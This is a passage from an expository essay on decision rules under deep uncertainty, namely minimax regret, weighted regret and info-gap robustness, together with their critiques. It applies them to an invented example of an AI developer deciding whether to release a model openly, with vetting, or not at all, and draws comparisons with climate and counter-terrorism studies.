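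Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, gives a reason for using the rule. Usually no option is best in every state, but one can look for an option that is never far from the best. An option's largest regret is the most it can fall short of the best option, so Manski calls the minimax-regret choice "uniformly nearest to optimal". In the example, a developer that chooses vetted access will do at most 80 worse than one that knew whether an attacker exists, whatever the probability *p* of a capable attacker.

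The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be. If there is an attacker, vetted access still ends at −130, which may be intolerable even though the best possible result was −50. The rule also gives 100 of lost benefit the same weight as 100 of extra harm. Many people think enabling an attack is worse than failing to provide a useful tool, and a developer who agrees has to build that into the harm figures.

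### Regret over a range of probabilities

The calculation so far allows *p* to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the record of past attacks justifies a narrower range, the developer can apply the rule to that range instead. Dominitz and Manski note that econometricians usually take the unknown state to be a probability distribution. In the release example, the state would be *p* itself. An option's regret at a given *p* is then the highest expected value of any option at that *p*, minus the option's own expected value.

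Let *p* lie between 0 and an upper bound *b*. Vetted access has a regret of 30 at *p* = 0, where open access would have been better. Open access has no regret until *p* reaches 3.75%. After that vetted access is better, and the regret of open access is

$$(70 - 200p) - (100 - 1{,}000p) = 800p - 30$$

At the top of the range this equals 800*b* − 30, which is less than 30 when *b* is below 7.5%. The rule therefore picks open access below that threshold and vetted access above it. The table compares these choices with those of maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by the worst probability in the range.

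| Upper end *b* | Largest regret: open | Largest regret: vetted | Largest regret: withholding | Minimax regret picks | Maxmin expected utility picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 30 | 100 | Open access | Vetted access |
| 9.5% | 46 | 30 | 100 | Vetted access | Vetted access |
| 28.5% | 198 | 30 | 100 | Vetted access | Vetted access |
| 47.5% | 351 | 30 | 100 | Vetted access | Withholding |
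| 100% | 850 | 80 | 100 | Vetted access | Withholding |

In this example, minimax regret is less cautious than maxmin expected utility at both ends of the table. With *b* at 5%, it selects open access, which has a possible regret of 10, over vetting, which has a possible regret of 30. It never selects withholding, because *p* might be zero, in which case withholding would give up 100. Under maxmin expected utility, the choice between vetting and withholding depended on whether AI has raised the rate of attacks threefold or fivefold. That dispute doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret.

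The low end of the range now matters too. A developer that puts *p* between 0 and 5% chooses open access, but one that puts it between 4% and 5% chooses vetted access, because open access is not better anywhere in that range. Under maxmin expected utility, both developers would make the same choice.

A record without catastrophic attacks also has more influence. If the rate of attacks is constant, 39 years without a catastrophic attack would bring the 95% upper limit below 7.5%, while bringing it below 3.75% would take 79 years. However, a new AI capability makes a constant rate just as doubtful as before.

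These results depend on whom the developer is compared with. Halpern and Leung's version, minimax expected regret, compares the developer with someone who knows whether the attacker will appear, rather than only the probability *p* that it will. The expected regret is 850*p* for open access and 30 + 50*p* for vetted access. If *p* can be anywhere from 0 to *b*, the developer switches from open to vetted access when *b* exceeds 3.75%, the same threshold as under maxmin expected utility. When *b* is 5%, the largest expected regret is 42.5 for open access and 32.5 for vetted access, so the developer vets.

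The first comparison seems fairer when *p* is a real frequency that better research could reveal, because research could not reveal what one particular stranger will do next year. But a developer that wanted to defend open access would also prefer the first comparison, so developers ought to say which comparison they are using before they do the calculation.

### Giving unlikely probabilities less weight

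Halpern and Leung point out that a set of probabilities has a sharp cutoff. If the limit is 9.5%, a *p* of 9.4% counts fully and a *p* of 9.6% doesn't count at all. They propose giving each probability a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well it predicts the evidence compared with the probability that predicts it best. The decision maker multiplies each expected regret by its weight before looking for the largest.

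After thirty years without an event, a yearly probability of *p* gets a weight of (1 − *p*)³⁰. The weight is 1 for *p* = 0, about 0.37 for *p* = 3.2% and 0.05 for *p* = 9.5%. The largest weighted regret is 10.3 for open access and 30 for vetted access, so the developer chooses open access. If AI may have tripled the rate since those years, the largest weighted regret for open access rises to 30.8, and the developer chooses vetted access by a margin of less than one unit.

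This method removes the arbitrary cut-off, but it relies even more on the quiet record. Halpern and Leung stress that their way of updating the weights is appropriate only if the process behind the evidence is stable. If attackers' tools change every year, the developer can't assume that stability.

### Sensitivity to severity

A small increase in harm would reverse the recommendation. If an attack under vetted access caused slightly more than 220 of harm instead of 200, the payoff would be just below −150 instead of −130. The regret of vetted access would then exceed 100, and the rule would recommend withholding.

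The regret of withholding is at most the benefit forgone, which is 100 in the example, but the regret of releasing grows with the harm. If an attack could be bad enough, minimax regret therefore requires withholding, however unlikely an attacker is. Maximin does the same, so its critics can reasonably question whether minimax regret is an improvement.

Using a range of probabilities partly answers them. Suppose an attack did ten times as much harm under every option. With no limit on *p*, the largest regret of vetted access would be 1,430, and the rule would favor withholding. If *p* is at most *b*, the regret of vetted access relative to withholding can't exceed 1,500*b* − 70, which is below 100 if *b* is less than about 11.3%. The thirty-year limit of 9.5% would still justify vetted access, but not if AI had tripled the rate of attacks.

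If the harm is a hundred times greater, the threshold falls to about 1.1%. The range makes probability matter again, but for the worst catastrophes the developer needs a very low upper bound on *p*, which is the hardest kind to establish from the evidence.

A more theoretical difficulty concerns axioms, the conditions that a sensible decision rule should satisfy. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If every payoff in one state is lower than every payoff in the others, a decision maker can ignore the bad state without breaking the axioms. Puppe and Schlag found that the result for minimax regret depends on the payoffs in a similar way.

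In the release table, every payoff with an attacker is negative and every payoff without one is zero or higher, so the two ranges do not overlap. The developer should clearly still take the attacker into account, but the reason has to come from outside these axioms.

### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose a regulator bans open access after the developer has decided on vetted access. The ban changes the minimax regret choice to withholding, though it should make no difference because the developer had already rejected open access. The best available result without an attacker falls from 100 to 70, which lowers the largest regret of withholding from 100 to 70. The largest regret of vetted access remains 80, so withholding now has the lower maximum, even though the attackers, safeguards and users are the same.

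In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing an option nobody would choose not change the choice among the rest. Chernoff was also an early source of axioms for such decision rules. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took his own axioms from one of Chernoff's discussion papers.

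Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes. It can continue, go back for more cupcakes, or stop and check. Checking has the lowest maximum regret, so minimax regret selects it. If the robot gets a fourth option, with twice the gains and losses of continuing, minimax regret selects continuing instead, even though the new option ties for the highest maximum regret.

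*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with the right costs. In the release example, open access and withholding are each best in at least one scenario, so a developer or its critics could exploit this to justify either one.

A supporter of open access could get it chosen by adding the option of publishing the model's weights, with invented values of 1,000 without an attacker and −5,000 with one. The largest regrets become 900 for open access, 930 for vetted access, 1,000 for withholding and 4,950 for publishing the weights, so the developer chooses open access. An opponent of release could instead add an emergency defence programme worth −100 without an attacker and 0 with one. The largest regrets are then 100 for withholding, 130 for vetted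 access and 200 for the programme, so the developer withholds.

This kind of manipulation has limits because minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition from the economist Jörg Stoye, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates as the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this condition, adding an option that isn't strictly best in any state cannot change the choice among the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a shop adds a plainly inferior product to make another look attractive. The enthusiast therefore has to argue that publishing the weights would be worth 1,000 if there were no attacker, and others can examine that claim.

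A narrower range of probabilities also helps in this example. Under the regulator's ban, with *p* between 0 and *b*, withholding has a largest regret of 70. Vetted access has no regret until *p* passes 46.7%, and its largest regret stays below 70 unless *b* exceeds about 93.3%. A developer that can rule out a near-certain attacker will therefore choose vetted access over withholding, whether or not open access is available.

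This does not solve the problem in general. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who knows only that the chance of her opponent's move is between 25% and 100%. Three of her four actions tie under minimax regret, but removing one of them breaks the tie between the other two.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses these failures of independence to detect ambiguity in people's choices. On this view, menu-dependent choices can be a sign that a person has no single probability they trust. That explains the behaviour, but it doesn't give the developer a good answer for the screened users who lost access because something else was banned.

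Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem because it does not depend on the menu, but Halpern and Leung's comparison of the rules shows that it breaks a different condition, called independence. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, it remains better after one mixes both with the same third option in the same proportions. Minimax regret satisfies independence as long as one adjusts the menu in the same way. Expected utility satisfies independence and does not depend on the menu.

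*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* includes the stronger result that any rule based only on regrets will depend on the menu of options unless it amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of weights on the scenarios. A developer that wants a regret rule that doesn't depend on the menu must therefore accept a probability for the attacker, which it was trying to avoid.

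### The hidden probability

A Bayesian may suspect that minimax regret assumes a probability anyway. One can find it by letting the developer choose at random. Suppose it offers vetted access with probability *m* and otherwise withholds. Its expected regret is 100 − 70*m* if there is no attacker and 80*m* if there is one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$100 - 70m = 80m \;\Rightarrow\; m = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

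Both regrets are then 53.3, well below the maximum regret of 80 from choosing vetted access outright. Including some chance of open access would raise the maximum regret.

A Bayesian who thinks that *p* is 46.7%, the break-even probability for vetted access and withholding, is indifferent between the two and would accept this mixture. She would not accept it at any other value of *p*, so a developer that randomises is behaving as if the chance of an attacker were 46.7%. Statisticians call this belief the least favourable prior because the expected regret of the best choice is highest under it.

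No evidence supports the figure of 46.7%, and it changes with the estimates of harm. If an attack under vetted access did 400 of harm instead of 200, the least favourable prior would be 20%, and the developer would release with a probability of only 29%. A belief about how likely an attacker is should not change when the safeguards get worse, because the table assumes that attackers do not respond to the developer's choice.

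Manski could reply that the developer doesn't have to believe the figure. The 53.3 limit on expected regret holds for every value of *p*, and 46.7% is the value at which the limit is hardest to meet. The objection is even weaker without randomisation, because vetted access is the best choice for any *p* between 3.75% and 46.7%, so choosing it doesn't commit the developer to a particular number. Any option that no other option or mixture dominates is best for some *p*, so one can find a hidden prior behind almost any sensible choice.

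But the implied value of *p* is still a useful check. If it is nearly one half when everyone involved agrees that *p* is below 1%, the calculation has left out something they know. They should narrow the range of *p* to reflect this and recalculate.

Randomising has practical problems too. Halpern and Leung note that it may be difficult or infeasible, and a company would struggle to explain to the public that it had rolled a die. Once the die has landed, the company's largest regret is again 80 or 100. If the company rolled the die at each quarterly review, it would have a 99% chance of releasing within a year. Randomising makes more sense for guards who vary their patrols so that a watching attacker can't predict them. Researchers have also applied minimax regret to these problems, known as security games.

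### Diversification

Manski has also argued for diversification, or giving different people different treatments when nobody knows which one works better. Suppose 1,000 patients have a new disease and there are two drugs, one of which cures everybody and the other nobody. If a doctor gives everyone the same drug, the regret could be 1,000 lives. If she gives each drug to half the patients, the regret is 500 lives whichever drug works. This reduces the largest regret in the same way as a coin toss, but it guarantees that 500 patients recover.

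A developer might hope to do the same by giving two-thirds of its screened users access to the model and refusing the rest. If benefits and harms both fell in proportion to access, this would produce the mixed strategy's 53.3 without rolling a die. Proportionality is a reasonable assumption for drugs because one patient's recovery does not usually depend on what another takes.

It is much less reasonable for catastrophic misuse, because a single attacker may be enough. If the developer admits two-thirds of the screened users and the attacker still gets in, the benefit falls to 46.7 but the harm is still 200. The outcome is −153.3 and the regret is 103.3, which is worse than the regret from admitting all of them (80) or withholding (100).

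A lottery for places would help somewhat if there were only one attacker, who applied only once. That attacker would have a one-in-three chance of being refused, so the expected harm would fall in proportion. With *n* attackers, any one of whom could cause the catastrophe, the chance that at least one gets in when the developer admits a share *f* of applicants is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If five attackers apply and the developer admits two-thirds of applicants at random, the chance that at least one attacker gets in is 99.6%. Even if the developer admitted only one applicant in ten, thirty attackers would have a 96% chance of getting at least one person in. One attacker with thirty false identities would have the same chance, and one who bought a legitimate user's password would not need to apply. But the benefits to honest users fall in proportion to the number admitted. Refusing users at random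 therefore gives up benefits for little protection, unless there are very few would-be attackers and they cannot try twice.

### A climate study with a hundred models

Climate economists have used minimax regret for years. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes earlier applications to carbon emissions and to investment in agricultural research. He thinks maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret is less so. Integrated assessment models, which represent the economy and the climate together, differ on basic matters such as how much damage warming does, and nobody can say how likely each model is to be right.

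Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 such models from published parts. They combined five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world could begin removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the best path for cutting emissions. They then tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 models, calculated its regret in each by subtracting its result from the best result for that model, and looked for the path whose largest regret was smallest.

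Within each model, Rennels and colleagues averaged over the probability distributions of uncertain quantities. They applied minimax regret only to the choice between models, where they had no probabilities they trusted. A release decision could combine the two methods similarly, averaging over the quantities a red team can measure and applying minimax regret to the rest.

The minimax regret path eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas some combinations of path and model reach 5°C. The path with the best average result, when every model has equal probability, reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later.

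Minimax regret favours the faster path because emitting too much carbon can cause far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much produces, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The worst cases come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Minimax regret is not always more cautious than averaging with equal probabilities. In the release example, it leads to vetted access, while setting *p* at 50% narrowly favored withholding.

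Some objections to minimax regret are weaker in the climate study. Each model's own best path is already among the 100 candidates, so adding another path cannot change the regrets of the existing ones, though the new path might win. A developer could copy this by including the best available response to each kind of attacker in its list of options. The result also doesn't depend entirely on the worst case. When the team ranked the paths by average regret instead of largest regret, the winner also reached zero emissions in 2050 and differed mainly after that.

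The choice of models still matters a lot. In one of the damage estimates, cold countries such as Mongolia eventually gain thousands of times their normal income from warming. Rennels and colleagues considered this unreasonable and capped the gains at 500% of baseline income in any year, while losses could reach 100%. The cap is sensible, but it is a judgement that affects the estimate behind many of the largest regrets. They also say that they had few models of the cost of cutting emissions to choose from, and that their paths don't adjust as people learn more. A fast path was still best when they tried a higher discount rate, which gives the future less weight, though they expect that a high enough rate could weaken the result.

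A developer trying to copy the study would have trouble finding the models. Rennels and colleagues could assemble a hundred because climate scientists and economists had spent decades building and publishing the parts, and could check some of them against measurements. For highly capable attackers, the developer would have to invent most of the columns, and adding one in which an attack under vetted access ended below −150 would be enough to make withholding the rule's choice.

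## Info-gap robustness

Info-gap theory starts from a single best estimate rather than a table of invented scenarios. The analyst states the result an option must deliver, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before the option falls short. That margin of error is the option's info-gap robustness.

The method comes from engineering. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces it with a beam that rests on a support at each end. The engineer has an estimate of the load, but the true load may differ from it by an unknown amount. The beam fails if the bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends it, exceeds a critical value *M*. If the beam has length *L* and the estimated load is the same number *φ* on every metre, the true load can exceed the estimate by

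$$\frac{8M}{L^2} - \varphi$$

on every metre before the beam fails. A shorter or stronger beam tolerates a larger error. The engineer can compare designs this way without saying how likely any load is.

### The three parts

An info-gap analysis has three parts. The outcome model gives the result of each option for each value of the uncertain quantity. The requirement is the least acceptable result. The uncertainty model is a family of nested sets around the estimate of the uncertain quantity. These sets grow with a number *a*, called the horizon of uncertainty, and at *a* = 0 the set contains only the estimate. The analyst doesn't have to say how large *a* is, whereas someone using a single set of probabilities has to choose that set's boundaries.

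In the release example, the model of outcomes is the expected value of each option when the probability of a capable attacker is *p*. Suppose the developer's best estimate of *p* is 1% and it requires an expected value of at least 40. (Both numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.) If *a* measures the error as a fraction of the estimate, the sets are

$$U(a) = \{\, p : |p - 1\%| \le a \times 1\%,\; 0 \le p \le 1 \,\}$$

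so at *a* = 2, for instance, *p* can be anywhere from 0 to 3%. The robustness of option *c* for a requirement *r* is then

$$\hat{a}(c, r) = \max \Big\{\, a \ge 0 : \min_{p \in U(a)} \mathbb{E}_p[w(c,s)] \ge r \,\Big\}$$

The minimum is the worst expected value in a set, and the maximum selects the largest set in which that value is still acceptable. If an option fails to meet the requirement even if the estimate is correct, its robustness is zero.

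Every option in the example does worse as *p* rises, so the worst case is always at the upper end of the set, 1%(1 + *a*). Open access is worth 100 − 1,000*p*, which falls to 40 when *p* reaches 6%, so its robustness is 5. Vetted access is worth 70 − 200*p*, which falls to 40 at 15%, so its robustness is 14. Withholding never reaches 40. A developer that needs 40 should therefore choose vetted access, which still yields 40 if the true probability is fifteen times the estimate, compared with six times for open access.

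### How the requirement decides

The choice can depend on the requirement. The table shows the highest *p* at which each option meets the requirement, with the robustness in brackets.

| Required expected value | Open access | Vetted access | Withholding | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% (1) | Fails | Fails | Open access |
| 65 | 3.5% (2.5) | 2.5% (1.5) | Fails | Open access |
| 40 | 6% (5) | 15% (14) | Fails | Vetted access |
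| 0 | 10% (9) | 35% (34) | Fails | Vetted access |
| −20 | 12% (11) | 45% (44) | 40% (39) | Vetted access |
| −40 | 14% (13) | 55% (54) | 80% (79) | Withholding |

Open access is the most robust option for requirements between 62.5 and 90, and no option meets a requirement above 90. Vetted access is the most robust between −23.3 and 62.5, and withholding is the most robust below −23.3. The switching points, 62.5 and −23.3, are the expected values at the break-even probabilities of 3.75% and 46.7%, respectively.

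Ben-Haim points out two general features of such results. The first is a trade-off, in that a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error. The second, which he calls zeroing, is that an option has no robustness for the result that the estimate predicts. For example, open access is worth 90 at the estimate of 1%, but a developer that chooses it in order to get 90 will get less if *p* is even slightly above 1%.

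Ben-Haim uses zeroing to argue against choosing the option with the best estimated result. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because every option has zero robustness at its own estimated value, as vetted access does at 68. The estimate misleads the developer only when the options' robustness curves cross, as they do here. He calls this an innovation dilemma and illustrates it with two investment portfolios, one of which has a higher but less certain estimated return. An investor should take the safer portfolio unless they need a high return.

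Ben-Haim accepts that the theory doesn't single out one rational decision, and describes robustness as a tool for exploring options. That is reasonable for an engineer, who usually gets the requirement from a building code or a customer. A developer would have to choose its own requirement, and the choice of what to measure may determine the release decision before anyone estimates *p*.

If the developer requires the expected value to be at least zero, withholding fails, because its expected value is −50*p*. If a regulator instead limits expected harm to 20 and ignores benefits, open access is acceptable up to a *p* of 2%, vetted access up to 10% and withholding up to 40%. Lowering the limit reduces all three thresholds but keeps their order, so withholding remains the most robust option.

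Ben-Haim allows for several requirements at once, and one of his ways of combining them is to use an option's lowest robustness across them. If the developer must keep expected harm to at most 20 and also deliver a net value of at least 40, open access has a robustness of 2%, vetted access has a robustness of 10%, and withholding fails. Vetted access is again the most robust option, and outsiders can see and dispute both limits.

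Some developers may already have some of what they need for an info-gap analysis. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the risk is proportional to the number of attempted attacks, so if the estimated risk were a fifth of the acceptable threshold, there could be five times as many attempts as the experts guessed before the risk crossed the threshold. Reporting that margin would be more informative than only claiming that the risk is acceptable, given how little anyone knows about the number of attempts.

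### Opportuneness

An estimate can also be wrong in the developer's favour. Opportuneness is the smallest error that would make a much better result possible. For a hoped-for result *g*,

$$\hat{\beta}(c, g) = \min \Big\{\, a \ge 0 : \max_{p \in U(a)} \mathbb{E}_p[w(c,s)] \ge g \,\Big\}$$

and a low number is good, because it means that a small piece of luck would be enough. If the developer hopes for 95, open access reaches it when *p* is 0.5%, which is an error of half the estimate. Vetted access is never worth more than 70, so no error is large enough.

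Open access therefore does better on opportuneness, while vetted access is more robust for a requirement of 40. Ben-Haim calls the two measures antagonistic when improving one worsens the other, and he leaves the balance to the decision maker. Opportuneness probably deserves little weight in a release decision, because with an estimate of 1%, the best possible surprise raises the expected value of open access only from 90 to 100, and the worst lowers it to −900.

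### Containers, borders and armies

Economists applied info-gap theory to counter-terrorism within a few years of Ben-Haim's first book on it (2001). In *Inspections To Avert Terrorism*, Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005) considered a port that inspects a sample of incoming shipping containers, one of which may hold a terrorist's weapon. The probability of an attack is unknown. More inspection always lowers the risk of a successful attack, but they showed that when the cost of inspecting is included, it doesn't always make the port more robust against falling below a minimum expected utility.

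An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a weapon that gets through does 1,000 of harm, and the port will accept a total expected cost of 50. Inspecting a share *x* of the containers costs 100*x*², because delays get worse as more containers wait. The highest attack probability that the port can tolerate is then

$$\frac{50 - 100x^2}{1{,}000\,(1-x)}$$

With no inspection, this is 5%. It rises to 5.9% if the port inspects 30% of containers, but falls back to 5% if it inspects half and to 0.3% if it inspects 70%, where the inspections alone cost 49 of the permitted 50.

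Stricter vetting of users could have the same effect. Suppose tighter screening reduced the harm from an attack to 100, but turned away so many honest users that the benefit fell from 70 to 45. The option would then meet the requirement of 40 only up to a *p* of 5%, compared with 15% under the looser screening.

Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, define security itself as a kind of robustness. A country has *N* identical routes by which a terrorist could attack and guards *n* of them, chosen at random. An attack on a guarded route always fails. An attack on an unguarded one causes a loss *L(m)*, which falls as the country spends more on mitigation, *m*. If the public will accept an expected loss of *K*, the country is secure up to an attack probability of

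$$\hat{p} = \frac{K\,N}{L(m)\,(N-n)}$$

Stranlund and Field call this probability the country's immunity. It is proportional to *K*, so a country with a fixed budget can double its immunity only by accepting twice the expected loss. If the country accepts no expected loss, its immunity is zero.

More surprisingly, Stranlund and Field conclude that a government with a larger security budget should spend more on defence and less on mitigation. Each extra guard adds more immunity than the one before. Suppose that a successful attack costs 1,000 and the acceptable expected loss is 50. Immunity is then 5% with no routes guarded, 10% with half, 20% with three-quarters and 50% with nine-tenths. A government that splits its budget well gets the same immunity from the last dollar spent on guards as from the last dollar spent on mitigation. As it adds guards, the last dollar spent on mitigation must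 therefore add more immunity too, and under the paper's assumptions this happens only if the government does less mitigation.

That advice holds only if terrorists don't care which route they use and can't tell which ones are guarded. If they could tell, they would pick an unguarded route, and guarding nine-tenths of the routes would protect no better than guarding none. An AI developer should be wary of the advice for the same reason. People who want to misuse a model can keep trying different ways to get past its safeguards, so the developer shouldn't cut spending on incident response just because it can afford better filters.

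In both of these models, only the probability of an attack is uncertain. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2015) allows for simultaneous errors in two estimates, the probability that a country is attacked in the next decade and the distribution of the damage. The government divides its defence budget between high-technology forces, which usually limit losses but are more likely to fail catastrophically, and large traditional forces. It chooses how much welfare, measured as a share of consumption, it is willing to give up, then looks for the budget that tolerates the largest fractional error in both estimates.

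| Acceptable loss of consumption | High-technology forces, share of GDP | Traditional forces, share of GDP | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 39% |
| 15% | 8.8% | 15.0% | 66% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 22.1% | 107% |

The budget in the top row maximises expected utility but has no robustness. Most of the extra money in the other rows goes to traditional forces, because they do more to prevent the worst losses. Ben-Gad and colleagues chose the formulas behind these numbers as an illustration, and suggest that a desire for robustness may help explain how governments actually spend.

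The table also shows that robustness can be expensive. To tolerate estimates that are wrong by a factor of about two, the government would have to spend a third of GDP on defence. For comparison, the paper cites a calculation that Britain spent about half of its GDP on the Second World War between 1940 and 1944. Estimates of rare attackers could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

### Sniedovich's critique

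The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has persistently opposed info-gap theory, and at the end of 2006 he started a campaign to contain its spread in Australia. He makes two main objections in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*.

One of Sniedovich's objections is that the method depends on an estimate that its own supporters admit is poor. He quotes Ben-Haim as writing in 2007 that the theory is useful precisely when the best models and data are highly uncertain. The estimate may then be little better than a rumour. The analyst still draws sets around it and stops at the first one in which the option fails, so the analysis does not test what happens further out, where the truth may well lie. Sniedovich calls this a "voodoo decision theory" because it is supposed to turn bad inputs into reliable decisions.

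He also argues that the method is not new, since robustness is a special case of Wald's maximin. One can see this by inventing a score. For a given option, let the score of a horizon *a* and a probability *p* be *a* if the option meets the requirement at *p*, and zero if it doesn't. Then

$$\hat{a}(c,r) = \max_{a \ge 0} \; \min_{p \in U(a)} \; \text{score}(a,p)$$

The worst score is *a* if the option meets the requirement everywhere in *U(a)*, and zero if it fails anywhere. The largest worst score across all values of *a* is therefore the robustness, so the formula has the form of maximin.

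Ben-Haim denies that his method is a worst-case analysis. He argues that it aims for an acceptable result rather than the best worst case, and that when uncertainty is unlimited, there is no worst case to plan for. Similarly, Ben-Gad and colleagues say their own model has "no known worst case" because the size of the error has no upper bound.

Both sides seem partly right. The formula is a maximin over the size of the error, but it can lead to a different choice than a maximin over outcomes. In the release example, maximin over outcomes leads to withholding, while info-gap robustness with a requirement of 40 leads to vetted access. Sniedovich quotes a claim from Ben-Haim's 2006 book that the theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". His second objection damages that claim more than the method's usefulness.

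Ben-Haim's point about unlimited uncertainty is not very persuasive for the probability of an attacker, which can't exceed 100%, but it is more persuasive for the harm an attack would do, which has no obvious ceiling. If each of the three options could cause arbitrarily large harm, maximin couldn't rank them, but the developer could still ask how far each harm estimate could be wrong.

The objection about poor estimates is more serious. Defenders of info-gap can answer that the estimate is the best one available, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be. In the lecture notes, Ben-Haim also writes that high robustness supports a decision if the sets realistically represent how the world may vary. An engineer can check this against experience for a steel beam, but nobody can check it with much confidence for attackers.

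The objection does not affect the first calculation in the release example. If the developer's estimate of *p* were 3% instead of 1%, open access would still meet the requirement of 40 for values of *p* up to 6%, and vetted access for values up to 15%. Their robustness would fall to 1 and 4, but vetted access would still be ahead. When only one quantity is uncertain and every option gets worse as it rises, the estimate only sets the units in which the analyst measures the error. Stranlund and Field avoid the problem by reporting the highest tolerable probability, which requires no estimate of the true one.

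### When the estimate changes the answer

The estimate starts to matter once a second quantity is uncertain. Suppose the 200 of harm under vetted access came from estimating that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the screening and safeguards and would then do the full 1,000 of harm. If *q* is that chance, vetted access is worth 70 − 1,000*pq*, which meets the requirement of 40 as long as *pq* is at most 3%.

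Now let both estimates be wrong by the same fraction, as in the defence model. With *p* estimated at 1%, vetted access survives until

$$1\% \times 20\% \times (1+a)^2 = 3\% \;\Rightarrow\; (1+a)^2 = 15 \;\Rightarrow\; a \approx 2.87$$

Open access has no safeguards to fail, so its robustness is still 5, which now makes it the more robust option. With *p* estimated at 3%, (1 + *a*)² is 5, so vetted access has a robustness of 1.24 and open access has a robustness of 1.

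| Estimate of *p* | Robustness of open access | Robustness of vetted access | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 2.87 | Open access |
| 2% | 2 | 1.74 | Open access |
| 3% | 1 | 1.24 | Vetted access |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.73 | Vetted access |

The choice changes when the estimate of *p* crosses 2.4%. Nobody has evidence that would distinguish a *p* of 2% from one of 3%, and the developer had the same problem with expected value. Sniedovich is right in this case that the answer can be no better than the guess it is based on.

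The result is also somewhat perverse. The lower estimate of *p* makes open access look safer mainly because the analysis allows the safeguards to get worse in step with the number of attackers. At the point where vetted access fails, *q* has risen from 20% to 77%. But the safeguards are the only part of the problem that the developer can test. If red-teaming justified assuming that the fractional error in *q* is at most a quarter of the error in *p*, the robustness of vetted access would be about 5.4, slightly more than that of open access.

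The robustness ranking also depends on whether error is measured as a fraction of each estimate or in percentage points. If the analyst adds the same number of percentage points to both estimates, with *p* estimated at 1%, open access tolerates an error of 5 points and vetted access tolerates about 9.3. Vetted access is now more robust, even though the evidence about attackers and safeguards has not changed.

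Ben-Haim would not consider the dependence on the sets' shape a flaw. In his beam example, he changes the shape to reflect what the engineer knows about the load, and the beam's calculated robustness can increase greatly when that knowledge rules out some patterns of loading. Real knowledge, such as a red team's results, is a good basis for choosing the shape. Without such knowledge, the shape is another guess, and it is harder for outsiders to see than a stated probability.

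A developer can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis with several estimates and shapes, and can also look at the whole range of possibilities at once. In a square with every value of *p* along one side and every value of *q* along the other, vetted access meets the requirement in about 13.5% of the area and open access in 6%. These shares shouldn't be read as probabilities, since that would treat every point as equally likely, but they show how much an analysis centred on *p* = 1% and *q* = 20% leaves out.

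### The link to sets of probabilities

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares info-gap theory with decision rules for sets of probabilities. In its example, inspectors choose how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250, where any animal might carry a dangerous disease with an unknown probability. Testing gets more expensive with each animal, slaughtering a herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and missing an infection costs 10 million.

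If the inspectors will accept an expected cost of up to 2.5 million, testing eight animals is the most robust choice, because it keeps the cost acceptable for any infection probability up to about 0.12% per animal. If they will accept only 500,000, testing two is the most robust choice, and the limit falls to about 0.02%.

Troffaes and Gosling then proved that the info-gap choice can match the choice under Γ-minimax, which is maxmin expected utility stated in terms of losses. This holds when the worst expected loss of every option rises steadily as the set of probabilities grows, and the requirement equals the best guaranteed result for the set in question.

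In the release example with one uncertain quantity, the theorem converts an upper bound on *p* into a requirement. If *p* is at most 9.5%, for instance, vetted access guarantees an expected value of 51, more than any other option can guarantee. A developer that requires 51 and maximises info-gap robustness therefore makes the same choice as one that uses maxmin expected utility with a bound of 9.5%.

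| Upper bound on *p* | Equivalent requirement | Choice under both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | Vetted access |
| 9.5% | 51 | Vetted access |
| 28.5% | 13 | Vetted access |
| 47.5% | −23.75 | Withholding |

They also proved a more general result about maximal options. An option is maximal if no other option has a better expected result for every probability in the set. As long as the worst expected losses rise with the size of the set, every info-gap choice is maximal for a suitable set, so the method will not lead to an option that is worse than some alternative for every probability in that set.

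This is a weak guarantee, because many options can be maximal. If the infection probability can be as high as 0.12%, testing any number of animals from one to eight is maximal, and the info-gap choice is eight, the most cautious of these. In the release example with *p* at most 15%, open access and vetted access are maximal, and only withholding is ruled out.

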